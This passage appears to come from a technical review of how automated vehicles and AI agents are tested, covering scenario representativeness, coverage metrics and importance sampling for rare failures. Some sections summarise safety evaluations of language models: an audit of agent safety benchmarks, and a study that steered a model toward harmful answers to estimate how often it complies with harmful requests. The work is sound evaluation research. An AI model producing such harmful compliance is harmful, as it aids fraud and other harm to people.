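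De Gelder and colleagues had already objected to such parameter-by-parameter comparisons because they ignore correlations. Suppose that real traffic has equal numbers of slow cars, which keep a gap of one second, and fast cars, which keep a gap of two, and that a generator swaps the gaps. The generated speeds and gaps each have the same distribution as the real ones, so the average distance between the distributions is zero. But every generated fast car keeps a one-second gap, which no fast car in the data did.

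### What the fitted density leaves out

Compression to four numbers smooths the braking. In the five hardest braking scenarios, it preserved the average deceleration, duration, initial speed and time gap, but lost the finer changes in acceleration. The noise comes from a normal distribution, which has no limits, so a draw can in principle have a negative time gap. Testers need a separate check to reject such draws.

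The method also assumes that scenarios within a category are independent draws from one distribution, but two braking manoeuvres a minute apart on the same trip are probably not independent. A random split puts scenarios from the same drivers and route into both the training and held-out sets. A good score therefore means that the generated braking resembles braking on that route, but is weak evidence of a resemblance to braking on other roads or in other countries.

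People choose which scenario categories to model. The 2022 study fitted only braking and cut-ins, so a car that swerves around debris has a probability of zero in its model, however common such cars are. Within a category, the probability never quite reaches zero, but de Gelder and colleagues warn that the sampler is unlikely to produce an emergency stop or a reckless cut-in if the recordings contain none. Oversampling dangerous cases doesn't solve this, because it can only draw more often from what the fitted density already contains.

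Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, object that such metrics treat sparse recordings as if they were the real world. They sort scenarios into categories such as "rain, city, night" and start with a prior, an assumption about how common each category is before any data are collected. If the prior has strength n₀ and gives a category the share y₀, then after n observations, k of them in that category, its estimated share is (n₀y₀ + k) / (n₀ + n). With 32 equally likely categories and 300 observations, a category with no observations gets 0.08% if n₀ is 8 and 0.55% if n₀ is 64. The method carries such ranges through to the final score, which it reports as an interval that is wide when data are sparse. It covers only the categories that someone has listed, and so far they have shown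 it only on a simplified numerical example.

### Whether the test results survive

Testers want representative parameters so that their tests give the right verdicts, but the metric does not measure verdicts. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) point out this gap in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* and test verdicts directly. They took cut-ins, braking scenarios and cut-outs (in which the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one) from drone recordings of German motorways. They simulated each scenario as recorded and in simplified form, using four driver models and three criteria for failure, and counted how often a simulated driver failed in both versions.

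Compressing each cut-in to four or five numbers generally gave the best agreement with the recordings, while five was best in every case for braking. These compressed descriptions did better than the ones in United Nations Regulation 157, which governs the approval of automated lane-keeping systems and assumes, for example, that a car cutting in keeps a constant speed. A cruder description, in which the other car changes lane instantly, caused many false failures because it gave the simulated driver less time to react.

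Compression worked badly for cut-outs. Two of the driver models brake late, and slight changes in another car's acceleration could reverse their results. The other two anticipate danger and rarely failed, but three or five numbers were too few to reproduce their few failures. An engineer cannot tell which of these cases applies from a good representativeness score alone. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest also simulating some recorded scenarios without simplification, which would reveal the problem.

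The choice of density matters even more for rare failures. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2025) fitted a kernel density estimate and a normalizing flow to 2,916 cut-ins, each described by four numbers. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to reshape a normal distribution to match the data. With enough data, the flow predicted held-out cut-ins better than the kernel method. But in simulations of a driver model on cut-ins drawn from each density, the kernel method gave a collision probability about 40 times higher than the flow did.

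They suspect that the kernel method puts too much weight on extreme values. Its noise adds h² to the variance of every parameter, which makes very short gaps more common than in the recordings. Its collision estimate also fell as they added data and the bells became narrower. But the kernel method predicted the most extreme held-out cut-ins at least as well as the flow did. Nobody knows the true collision probability, so the comparison doesn't settle which estimate to trust, and a tester who reported only one would give a false impression of precision.

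### Synthetic and real collisions compared

In *Synthetic versus real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) of Lund University and King's College London compared 1,049 generated collisions with 282 real ones. The generated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public set of simulated scenarios in San Francisco. Companies testing automated vehicles had reported the real ones to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and the researchers included only reports in which the vehicle was driving itself. Five attributes were available for both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision.

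| | Real collisions | Synthetic collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 87% | 51% |
| Rain | 5% | 49% |
| Daylight | 63% | 50% |
| Dry road | 94% | 51% |
| No unusual road conditions | 97% | 100% |
| Rear-end collision | 63% | 41% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10% |

The proportions differ widely, but individual collisions in the synthetic and real sets are similar. Song and colleagues encoded each collision as a string of 32 zeros and ones, one for each possible value of each attribute, then compressed the strings to six numbers and measured the distances between them. Of the 24 different combinations in the synthetic set, 17 also occurred in the real one. The other seven were no further from their nearest real collision than some real collisions were from their own nearest real neighbour.

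The similarity is weak evidence of realism because the five attributes include no speeds, positions or manoeuvres, so two very different crashes can count as identical. Still, the contrast explains how *Reality Bites* (2024) could treat DeepScenario's scenarios as realistic on the grounds that the generator works under realistic constraints. Such constraints can make each scenario plausible without making the set representative.

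DeepScenario's developers searched for dangerous situations instead of fitting distributions to real traffic. They used two kinds of weather and two times of day about equally often, which largely explains the even split between clear weather and rain. The comparison therefore does not test fitted sampling, though it gives an idea of how far a set can drift without it. Other differences may come from the driving software, which differed between the two sets, or from the companies' test schedules. Song and colleagues could not say whether rain makes collisions more likely because they did not know how many miles the companies drove in the rain.

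A tester could correct part of the mismatch afterwards by counting each rainy synthetic collision as a tenth of a collision and each clear-weather one as 1.7. But reweighting can't account for the 24 of the 282 real collisions that happened in cloudy or foggy weather, because DeepScenario never simulated those conditions.

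## Coverage: what share of roads, or of tool calls, has been tested

Testers measure coverage to find gaps, such as the missing fog in DeepScenario, before they rely on the results. A coverage figure divides what the tests exercised, which a program can easily record, by everything they should have exercised, which testers have to decide.

### Three possible denominators

Suppose an operational design domain includes T-junctions where the side road joins at any angle from 30 to 150 degrees. The simplest denominator for coverage is this 120-degree range. A tester can split it into intervals and count how many contain a test.

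The tester can also weight each interval by how often its angles occur on real roads, so that coverage is the share of the total probability mass tested. If the angles follow a normal distribution with a mean of 90 degrees and a standard deviation of 7, as in the example from the Aachen tool, 95% of them lie between about 76 and 104 degrees. A suite that tests only those angles covers 95% of the mass but only 27 of the 120 degrees, or 23% of the range, and leaves out every sharp-angled junction.

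The gap between the two figures grows with the number of parameters. For ten independent parameters of this kind, covering 95% of the joint mass requires the middle 99.5% of each distribution, which is about 0.327 of each range. The suite then covers 0.327¹⁰ of the parameter space, or roughly 0.0014%.

Measuring coverage by probability mass suits a tester who wants to estimate how often the vehicle will fail, while measuring it by range is better suited to finding faults that ordinary situations don't trigger. Coverage of the range depends on where the engineer set the limits, however. If the domain ran from 10 to 170 degrees, the same suite would cover only 17% of it.

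Testers can also group situations they expect the system to handle alike into classes, then count the classes that contain at least one test. This works even when the situations can't be described with numbers. If the shop's return policy has twelve clauses, each treated as a class, and the tests trigger nine of them, coverage is 75%. That figure is misleading if the system handles cases within a class differently.

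### Ten parameters with five values each

Ten parameters with five possible values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one minute per run, a single simulator would need more than 18 years to test them all.

Pairwise testing requires only that every two values of different parameters occur together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the tests must cover 1,125 combinations. A single test covers 45 of them, so the tester needs at least 25 tests, and known constructions use fewer than 50.

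Pairwise testing needs fewer tests, but it can miss failures that occur only when three parameters take particular values. The driving function that Konthala and colleagues tested failed in left-hand curves with 3.5 m lanes and a radius below 177 m. A pairwise suite might contain a left-hand curve of 150 m with 4 m lanes, a left-hand curve of 400 m with 3.5 m lanes, and a right-hand curve of 150 m with 3.5 m lanes. The function would pass all three tests, even though together they include every pair of values involved in the failure. Ten parameters have 15,000 combinations of three values, and 50 tests can cover at most 6,000 of them.

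Pairwise testing also doesn't account for how often combinations occur, and the tester has to exclude impossible ones by hand. But it works as well for payment methods as for lane widths, so agent testers could adopt it without fitting any distribution.

### Roads assembled for variety

RoadGen, the generator that joins ready-made road parts, is designed for variety instead of realistic frequency. Its eight parts are a straight, a curve, a change in the number of lanes, a fork, a T-junction, a crossroads, a U-shaped road and a roundabout. Yang and colleagues wrote 242 templates for these parts, with one to six lanes and different lane markings. The program extends a network from an open road end, using the template it has used least among those that fit. If the new part would overlap existing roads, the program tries the next template. It therefore gives straight roads no preference over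 U-shaped ones, although drivers meet straight roads far more often.

Yang and colleagues ran RoadGen and a program that picks parts at random for 24 hours each, then removed networks that repeated an earlier topology. With seven parts per network, RoadGen produced 571 distinct networks and the random program 551. Across all sizes, RoadGen produced an average of 3.9% more distinct networks. However, 67% of RoadGen's seven-part networks were distinct, against 56% of the random program's.

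Because there are exactly 242 templates, we can calculate the share that a test suite has used. We can't calculate a similar share for the 571 distinct networks, because nobody knows how many topologies are possible. A suite that used every template would still miss some road geometry. Roads at RoadGen's T-junctions always meet at a right angle, so the suite would contain none of the oblique junctions in the Berlin data.

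### Routes that count as the same

On a map of San Francisco made for a driving simulator, over 90% of the possible routes have similar roads and junctions, so a test vehicle that drove them all would mostly repeat itself. Route coverage avoids this by cutting journeys into short routes, each with one road, one junction and another road. It then groups routes by whether the junction has a traffic light, a stop sign, or crosswalks on the way in and out; how its roads connect; and how many lane changes the vehicle makes before and after it. Testers drive one route from each group.

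The denominator is the number of groups on the map, which a program can count. But one route per group is too few, because the features do not include lane width, which strongly affected Konthala and colleagues' driving function. A tester could use the groups to make sure every type of junction appears, and draw several variants within each group from fitted distributions.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity controllable road network generation for virtual testing of autonomous driving*, remove repetition from the roads instead. Real networks contain long straights where little happens. Their generator takes the geometry of junctions, merges and exits from a map of Xi'an and packs them closely together. The road before a merge gets only the length

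l = max((v₁² − v₀²)/2a + v₁t, l₁),

where v₀ is the vehicle's initial speed, v₁ the speed for the test, a the acceleration, t the duration of the encounter and l₁ the sight distance that Chinese road rules demand. A vehicle that accelerates from 10 to 15 m/s at 2 m/s² for a five-second encounter needs 31 + 75 = 106 m, unless the rules require more.

Zhu and colleagues generated 4,500 road networks at 15 levels of complexity, measured by the number of points where vehicles' paths merge, split or cross. A vehicle on these networks drove 32.4% less distance than on real roads to pass the same number of junctions and other road elements. Each simulated kilometre therefore contains about 48% more elements, so a failure rate per simulated kilometre would overstate the rate on real roads. The elements' shapes match the map data with an average error below 1.5%, but their spacing is deliberately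 unrealistic.

### What standards ask for, and how Nuro checks its domain

ISO 34505, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2025), includes methods for evaluating how well test cases cover a vehicle's functional and technical requirements, its operational domain and the test criteria. Its chapter on evaluating completed tests requires developers to examine how often the tested situations occur on the road, which it calls exposure in reality, but only recommends that they examine coverage.

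United Nations rules will be stricter. In June, a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation, which requires manufacturers to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (operational design domain). Foretellix has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software for measuring coverage, but the quoted wording is clear enough. Manufacturers may choose their own denominator and have to defend it to an assessor. The United Nations (2026) will consider the regulation adopted unless governments object within six months of its notice, which followed the final draft in July.

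In March 2026, Nuro, an American developer of automated vehicles, described how it validates its own domain. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. Finding such gaps requires a list of what should be covered. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nuro and Stanford University, takes its list from a large American study of human drivers, which distinguished 95 types of conflict, such as a car turning across another's path.

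They cut recordings into scenes of about ten seconds around interesting events, and people mark which conflicts each scene contains. They train a vision-language model on these labels and use it to label many more scenes. They then train a smaller model to predict the labels from data the vehicle's perception software has already computed, so it needs little enough computation to run on large collections of recordings.

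The list of conflict types that serves as the denominator was fixed before Nuro looked at its own data, so the gaps in coverage of that list are real. But the list describes conflicts that human drivers get into, and it might omit a type peculiar to automated vehicles. For rare conflicts, a single wrong label could also make an empty category look covered. Manufacturers that derive scenarios from recordings need to know whether the recordings cover every relevant part of the domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) develops measures for this.

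### Auditing safety tests for tool calls

Agent developers have no comparable list. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) finds no widely accepted standard for when a set of agent tests is adequate, and reports that developers rely on project-specific judgments.

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what existing safety tests leave out. Their tool, SafeAudit, uses a language model to list sequences of tool calls that an ordinary user might trigger, and to work out where each could go wrong. For instance, the agent may pick one of several search matches without asking. The model then writes full test cases around each pattern, varying the user's job, the business and how much freedom the user gives the agent. The users are not malicious, and the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes.

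Chen and colleagues count a generated case as new if safety rules written for an existing benchmark don't make it safe. A language model writes a rule for each test in the benchmark, and the researchers reduce the rules to a compact set that still prevents the benchmark's failures. They add these rules to the agent's instructions one at a time and drop every generated case that becomes safe. Cases that are still unsafe after the last rule count as uncovered. In effect, this puts two failures in the same class if one rule prevents both.

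The audit took four environments, such as email or online shopping, from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench contains everyday tasks, AgentHarm harmful tools, and ToolSafety misuse of external tools. SafeAudit wrote 500 cases per environment. These are the average shares of uncovered cases for three inexpensive models:

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
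| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

Chen and colleagues put the uncovered share at more than 20%. The average over all 36 combinations of model and environment is 31%, although 17 of them are below 20%. That average is a share of the cases that SafeAudit wrote, not of all unsafe patterns. Chen and colleagues do not claim to measure absolute completeness, because the possible unsafe interactions are unlimited.

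The uncovered rate depends heavily on the method used to generate the extra tests, so it does not measure only what the benchmark lacks. In the health environment with GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 70% with SafeAudit, 22% with an older method based on risk categories, and 20% when the researchers simply asked a language model for unsafe cases. The rate also depends on the agent. In five environments of Agent-SafetyBench, it was 7% to 13% for GPT-5 and 28% to 46% for the open model Qwen3-32B. Scoring errors also matter at rates as low as GPT-5's, because the model that judged whether behaviour was safe has an accuracy of 91.5%.

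Chen and colleagues also tested larger budgets in two environments, evaluating the first 10 cases from a pool of 1,000, then the first 20, and so on up to 100. The uncovered rate rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a gradual approach to broader coverage. But any proportion levels off as a sample grows, even if the generator never produces whole kinds of failure. Counting how many new rules the uncovered cases require would be more informative. If that number kept rising with the budget, there would be more kinds of failure left to find.

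The audit is better evidence that gaps exist than of their size. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered unsafe cases involved a cause of failure, a point of failure or a kind of scenario that the benchmark did not contain.

### Counting conditions in the agent's code

Part of an agent is ordinary software: the program that reads the language model's replies, runs the tools and determines what happens next. For this part, the denominator of coverage is easy to count. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' own tests for ten widely used open-source agents. They sampled 700 conditions in the code that depend on the model's output, such as whether a reply contains a tool call. A condition is fully covered if the tests exercise all its outcomes.

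The tests fully covered 25.57% of the conditions, partly covered 24.57% and never reached the remaining 49.86%. Full coverage was highest for conditions that handle tool actions, at 38.18%. It was lowest for conditions that control orchestration (the order in which the agent's parts do their work), at 14.29%, or 14 of 98. Xiong and colleagues suggest that tool calls are easier to test because they follow a written format, whereas orchestration depends on everything that happened earlier in the run.

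Xiong and colleagues built a generator that writes tests for the uncovered code, and it found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown. But a test can run faulty code without detecting the fault. When the researchers planted artificial faults in the code that depends on the model's output, the developers' tests ran the code containing about a quarter of them and still passed.

However, the denominator is the amount of code, not the range of situations the agent may meet. Two tests, one with a tool call and one without, can fully cover the condition "does the reply contain a tool call?", but they don't show whether the agent calls the right tool for a customer whose parcel arrived broken.

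### AgentAssay's five fractions

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines coverage for the behaviour of the whole agent. The overall figure is the geometric mean of five parts,

C = (C_tool · C_path · C_state · C_boundary · C_model)^(1/5),

so it is zero if any part is zero.

| Part | What the tests exercised | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called | Tools available |
| Boundary | Extreme input values tried | Extreme values defined for the tools |
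| Model | Language models tested | Language models the agent should support |
| Path | Distinct sequences of actions seen | Estimated number of possible sequences |
| State | Distinct states seen | None |

Tool coverage is the share of available tools that the tests call, and the total can be counted. If the tests call three of ten tools, coverage is 30%, even if each of the three gets only a single trivial call. Boundary and model coverage also have countable totals, though someone has to decide what the extreme values of a text field are.

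For paths, Bhardwaj borrows a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If the tests produced d distinct paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ twice, the estimated total is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Suppose 200 runs produce 40 paths, 20 of them seen once and 10 seen twice. The estimated total is 40 + 400/20 = 60, so path coverage is 67%. If another run reveals a new path, the estimated total rises to 41 + 441/20 ≈ 63 and coverage falls to 65%, even though the suite has tested one more path. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this can happen with small suites.

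A greater weakness is that the estimate applies only to paths that similar tests would produce. If every simulated customer returns a single item, the formula can't be used to predict what the agent does when a customer returns five.

State coverage is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states seen, after grouping similar ones, and λ is the number the tester expects for this class of agent. A suite that reaches 100 states scores 86% if λ is 50. It scores 63% if λ is 100, as does any suite that reaches exactly the expected number. The score can show whether one suite explores more than another, but it is not the share of possible states that have been tested.

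Agent testers could get a better denominator for path coverage from real use. AgentAssay can calculate coverage from recordings of an agent, so a tester could take the paths in recordings of real use as the total and count how many the tests reproduce. The tester could also use the recordings to estimate the missing probability mass, which is the chance that the next run takes a path never seen before. By a standard result in statistics, this is about f₁ divided by the number of runs. If the 200 runs above were real customer conversations, it would be 20/200, or 10%. The 40 known paths would then be only two thirds of the estimated number of paths but would account for about 90% of customer conversations.

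## Rare failures: sampling hard cases and correcting for it

Coverage shows which situations the tests have reached, but not how often the system will fail in use. To estimate the failure rate, testers need a fitted distribution. Suppose the shop draws 1,000 returns from a distribution fitted to its order history, and the agent mishandles 20 of them. If the fit and the simulation are good, the shop can expect the agent to mishandle about 2% of real returns. If an engineer had picked the 1,000 returns by hand, the 2% rate would apply only to those returns.

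In symbols, the failure rate is

μ = Σ P(x) f(x),

where P(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and f(x) is the probability that the system fails in it. P is the baseline distribution, and in practice testers have to put their fitted distribution in its place.

### Ten million tests for one failure rate

After n random tests of a system that fails with probability p, the standard error of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work out what this means for a system that fails once in 100,000 cases. To measure that rate with a standard error of one in a million, a tester needs about

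n ≈ p/ε² = 10⁻⁵/(10⁻⁶)² = 10⁷

tests, where ε is the standard error.

Those tests would produce about 100 failures, and the precision depends almost entirely on that number. With k failures, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, so 100 failures give 10%. The same rule gives the 96 deaths that Kalra and Paddock required for a 95% margin of 20%, since 1.96/√96 is 0.20. A system that fails a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many tests for the same relative precision, and nearly all the extra tests are passes.

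### Weighting the failures back

Testers can collect failures faster by drawing hard cases more often than they occur, as long as they correct for it afterwards. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The correction comes from multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q(x), where q is the new distribution that testers draw from.

μ = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of f(x) · P(x)/q(x) over scenarios drawn from q. A tester can therefore draw n scenarios from q, run them, and calculate

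μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. The ratio P/q is the weight of the test. A failure in a scenario that the tester drew 50 times too often counts as a fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose 1% of the shop's returns involve a gift card, and the agent mishandles 5% of those but only 0.01% of the others. The shop runs 10,000 tests and uses gift cards in half of them. On average, it gets these results:

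| Type of return | Share of real returns | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift card | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 250 | 5.00 |
| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0.5 | 0.99 |

The weighted failures add up to 5.99 in 10,000 tests, or 0.0599%, which is the true rate. The unweighted failure rate in these tests is about 2.5%, more than 40 times the true rate.

The method's one strict requirement, called the support condition, is that q(x) must be above zero wherever P(x) f(x) is. If the shop tested only gift-card returns, its estimate would settle at 0.05% however many tests it ran, because the tests would never include the failures among ordinary returns, and nothing in the results would show that they were missing. Testers usually guard against this by mixing some of the baseline into q, a practice called defensive sampling.

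The more concentrated the failures are, the fewer tests the method needs compared with random sampling. In the shop, one failure in six happens in an ordinary return, so even the best split between the two groups, with gift cards in about 18% of tests, only cuts the number of tests to about a quarter. If ordinary returns never failed, the shop could test gift cards alone and would need about a hundredth as many tests as with random sampling.

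### Changing a few manoeuvres in ordinary traffic

Traffic is harder to reweight than a list of returns, because every surrounding car makes a new choice every second. A test's weight is the product of the weights of the choices the tester altered. If 50 altered choices each had a weight of either ½ or 2, the product could range from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10¹⁵, and a few tests with enormous weights would determine the result.

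Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, solved this by altering very few of the simulated cars' manoeuvres. They first modelled ordinary motorway traffic using recordings from University of Michigan programmes, which contain about 186 million data points and 14,000 lane changes. Every second, each simulated car picks at random from 33 manoeuvres (a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations), with probabilities matching how often the recorded drivers chose each one at similar speeds and distances.

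Next, a program calculates the criticality of each manoeuvre, which is its natural probability multiplied by the probability that it leads to a crash with the tested vehicle. The testers don't know how that vehicle will react, so a standard driver model stands in for it. At most moments every criticality is zero and traffic continues as normal. Otherwise the program selects the car with the highest total and draws its manoeuvre from

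q(u) = ε P(u) + (1 − ε) V(u)/C,

where u is a manoeuvre, V(u) its criticality, C the sum of the criticalities of all that car's manoeuvres, and ε the share of natural behaviour kept in the mix. Because ε is above zero, every natural manoeuvre stays possible and the support condition holds.

Suppose a neighbouring car normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in, and cutting in is its only dangerous option. With ε = 0.5, it now cuts in about half the time, and any resulting crash has a weight of about 0.0002. If it does something harmless instead, the weight is 2. A poor stand-in for the tested vehicle would lead the program to choose the wrong moments. This would make testing less efficient but would not bias the estimate.

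The program changed only 1.5% to 1.7% of the manoeuvres near the tested vehicle. Feng and colleagues tried it on two simulated vehicles and counted how many 400 m test drives were needed to bring the margin of error down to 30%. The number fell from 43.9 million to 87,400 for a rule-based driver, a factor of about 500, and from 141 million to 23,200 for a driver trained by reinforcement learning, a factor of about 6,000. An agent tester could copy the idea by letting a simulated customer and the shop's tools behave normally except at one call, where the payment service times out.

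In that study, the engineers calculated criticality using formulas they had designed by hand. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to decide how often to make a dangerous manoeuvre. Training on all the data failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed those moments, which made up more than 99% of the total. On a simulated two-lane motorway, testing a vehicle in the resulting traffic took about 2,100 times fewer tests than in ordinary traffic.

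They also checked the correction directly, which few teams have the resources to do, by running 234 million tests in ordinary traffic and 3.15 million in the altered traffic. The tested vehicle crashed once per 6.3 million ordinary tests and once per about 310 altered ones. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the margin of error. On two physical test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual ones, 156 and 117 runs were enough for the same precision. Ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million runs on each track, so nobody can check those two estimates in the same way.

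### Maths problems with changeable numbers

Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to language models, where there is no physics and there are no continuous quantities. They took nine templates based on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. To limit the cost, they ran three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every problem several times, and they scored the majority answer.

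The failures clustered around single values. In one template, a fraction of a juggler's balls are golf balls, and a fraction of those are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on this template. With 84 golf balls, for example, it gave 12 blue ones instead of 24. Qwen failed mostly on a recipe with a ratio of sugar to one cup of water, where it converted the cup into 16 teaspoons without being asked to.

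A tester does not know such values in advance, so Kim and colleagues find them with the cross-entropy method, a general technique for learning where rare events happen:

1. Start with a distribution Q in which every value of every parameter is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from Q, run the model and keep the failures.
3. For each value, such as 2/7, calculate its share of the failures. Weight each failure by P/Q, so that values drawn too often do not look worse than they are.
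4. Move Q a tenth of the way towards these shares. If there were no failures, leave Q unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix in a share λ of the baseline, which keeps every weight below 1/λ, and estimate the failure rate with the weighted formula.

If the blue fraction had ten possible values, 2/7 would start with a probability of 10%. With 82% of the failures occurring at 2/7, its probability would rise to 17% after one round and 57% after ten. Q treats the parameters as independent, so it can make 2/7 more common but can't represent the fact that 2/7 is harmful only together with a certain number of balls.

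The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a template where most of its failures involved the number 35. With λ = 0.1, however, 40 of the 52 reported savings were below a factor of 5, and only six were above 10. In two cases the method needed slightly more tests than random sampling. Based on the shop example, we would expect modest savings like these when failures are only partly concentrated.

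Majority voting contributed a lot to the best result. The saving was 156 with 16 answers per problem, 2.75 with eight and 1.06 with four. Voting removes accidental slips and leaves the errors that a model makes consistently, which are easier to locate. But an agent that issues a refund usually acts on its first answer, so its real failure rate includes the accidental slips. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work less well in that case.

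They also did not demonstrate it at the reliability in their title, one failure in 100,000. On the template they use to compare the models, the failure rates were 0.025% to 0.061%, or 25 to 61 in 100,000. They left out combinations of model and template where the model failed too rarely, because a batch without failures gives no information for updating Q (step 4). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the event and returns an estimate of zero, which a reader could mistake for perfect safety.

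### A precise answer for the wrong population

Kim and colleagues used a uniform baseline in the maths study and did not fit it to the problems that people give to language models. Their failure rates therefore assume that 2/7 is as common as any other fraction on the list. If 2/7 were one of ten equally likely values in the baseline but made up only 1% of real use, gpt-oss-20b's failure rate on that template would be 72% lower than estimated. The experiments show that importance sampling can work on words and numbers, but they provide no evidence about fitted distributions.

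A wrong baseline can also make a system look too safe. Suppose the shop fitted its distribution in autumn, when 1% of returns involved a gift card, but the share rises to 3% after Christmas. The agent still fails on 5% of gift-card returns and 0.01% of the others. The shop's estimate was

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.060%,

but the true rate is now

0.97 × 0.01% + 0.03 × 5% = 0.160%,

about 2.7 times as high. Running more tests would not help, since it would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.060%. When researchers call an importance-sampling estimate unbiased, they mean that it agrees on average with the baseline they chose.

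Once somebody notices the error, the shop can correct it without rerunning its 10,000 tests, because only P in the weights has changed. The gift-card weight rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the other falls from 1.98 to 1.94, and the same failures now give a failure rate of 0.160%. Testers should therefore keep the parameters of every test and publish failure rates by group, so that others can use their own shares. This correction works only for differences that the parameters describe, and it cannot supply cases that the tests never contained, such as the fog missing from DeepScenario.

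Driving has the same weakness. The two densities that de Gelder and colleagues fitted to the same cut-ins gave collision probabilities that differed by a factor of about 40. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes a volume-based method that leaves out the probabilities and measures how much of the scenario space is dangerous. But that measure is not a failure rate, and like coverage of a range, it depends on where engineers set the limits of the space.

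Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, instead adjust the baseline to match accident statistics. Recordings of ordinary driving contain so few crashes that simulated traffic built from them may crash too often or too seldom. They therefore give each simulated driver a small probability of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, and adjust the probabilities of different human errors until the mix of crash types resembles the real one. The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because they adjusted the simulation to match accident statistics, the close match is not independent evidence that the simulated drivers behave realistically.

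*Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this traffic to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban test track. The tests bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave it the exact positions of other road users. It had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, 1,000 times the human rate. With a gap that large, a baseline that was wrong by a factor of 2.7 would not change the conclusion that Autoware is less safe than human drivers, but the same error could change the conclusion for a vehicle about as safe as a human driver.

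There is no public register of AI agent failures comparable to Michigan's crash records. OpenAI's deployment simulation, discussed later, instead forecasts failures from real user traffic.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The examples so far have involved rare situations, such as a cut-in, a gift card or the fraction 2/7. A language model can also fail rarely in an ordinary situation, because its output is partly random. The same prompt may get 9,999 good answers and one bad one. The overall failure rate combines both kinds of rarity, since P(x) is how common the input is and f(x) is how often the model fails on it.

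*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured f(x) for 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a fraudulent email. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A test with one run per prompt would have missed nearly all of these failures.

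To avoid running each request 10,000 times, they make an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the unsafe version and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

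Here the baseline cannot be wrong the way the shop's was, because testers can read the exact probability of every answer from the model under test. To do so, they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model rarely have. The estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testers still have to know how users phrase their requests.

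## Synthetic patients and file systems: fitted sampling without physics

Kim and colleagues' maths study doesn't settle whether fitted sampling works where physics doesn't limit what can be sampled. Engineers have tried it in two such domains, file systems and health records. A disk can hold any arrangement of folders that fits on it. Illness follows biology, but a health record can contain biologically impossible entries.

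### Folders and files from 60,000 PCs

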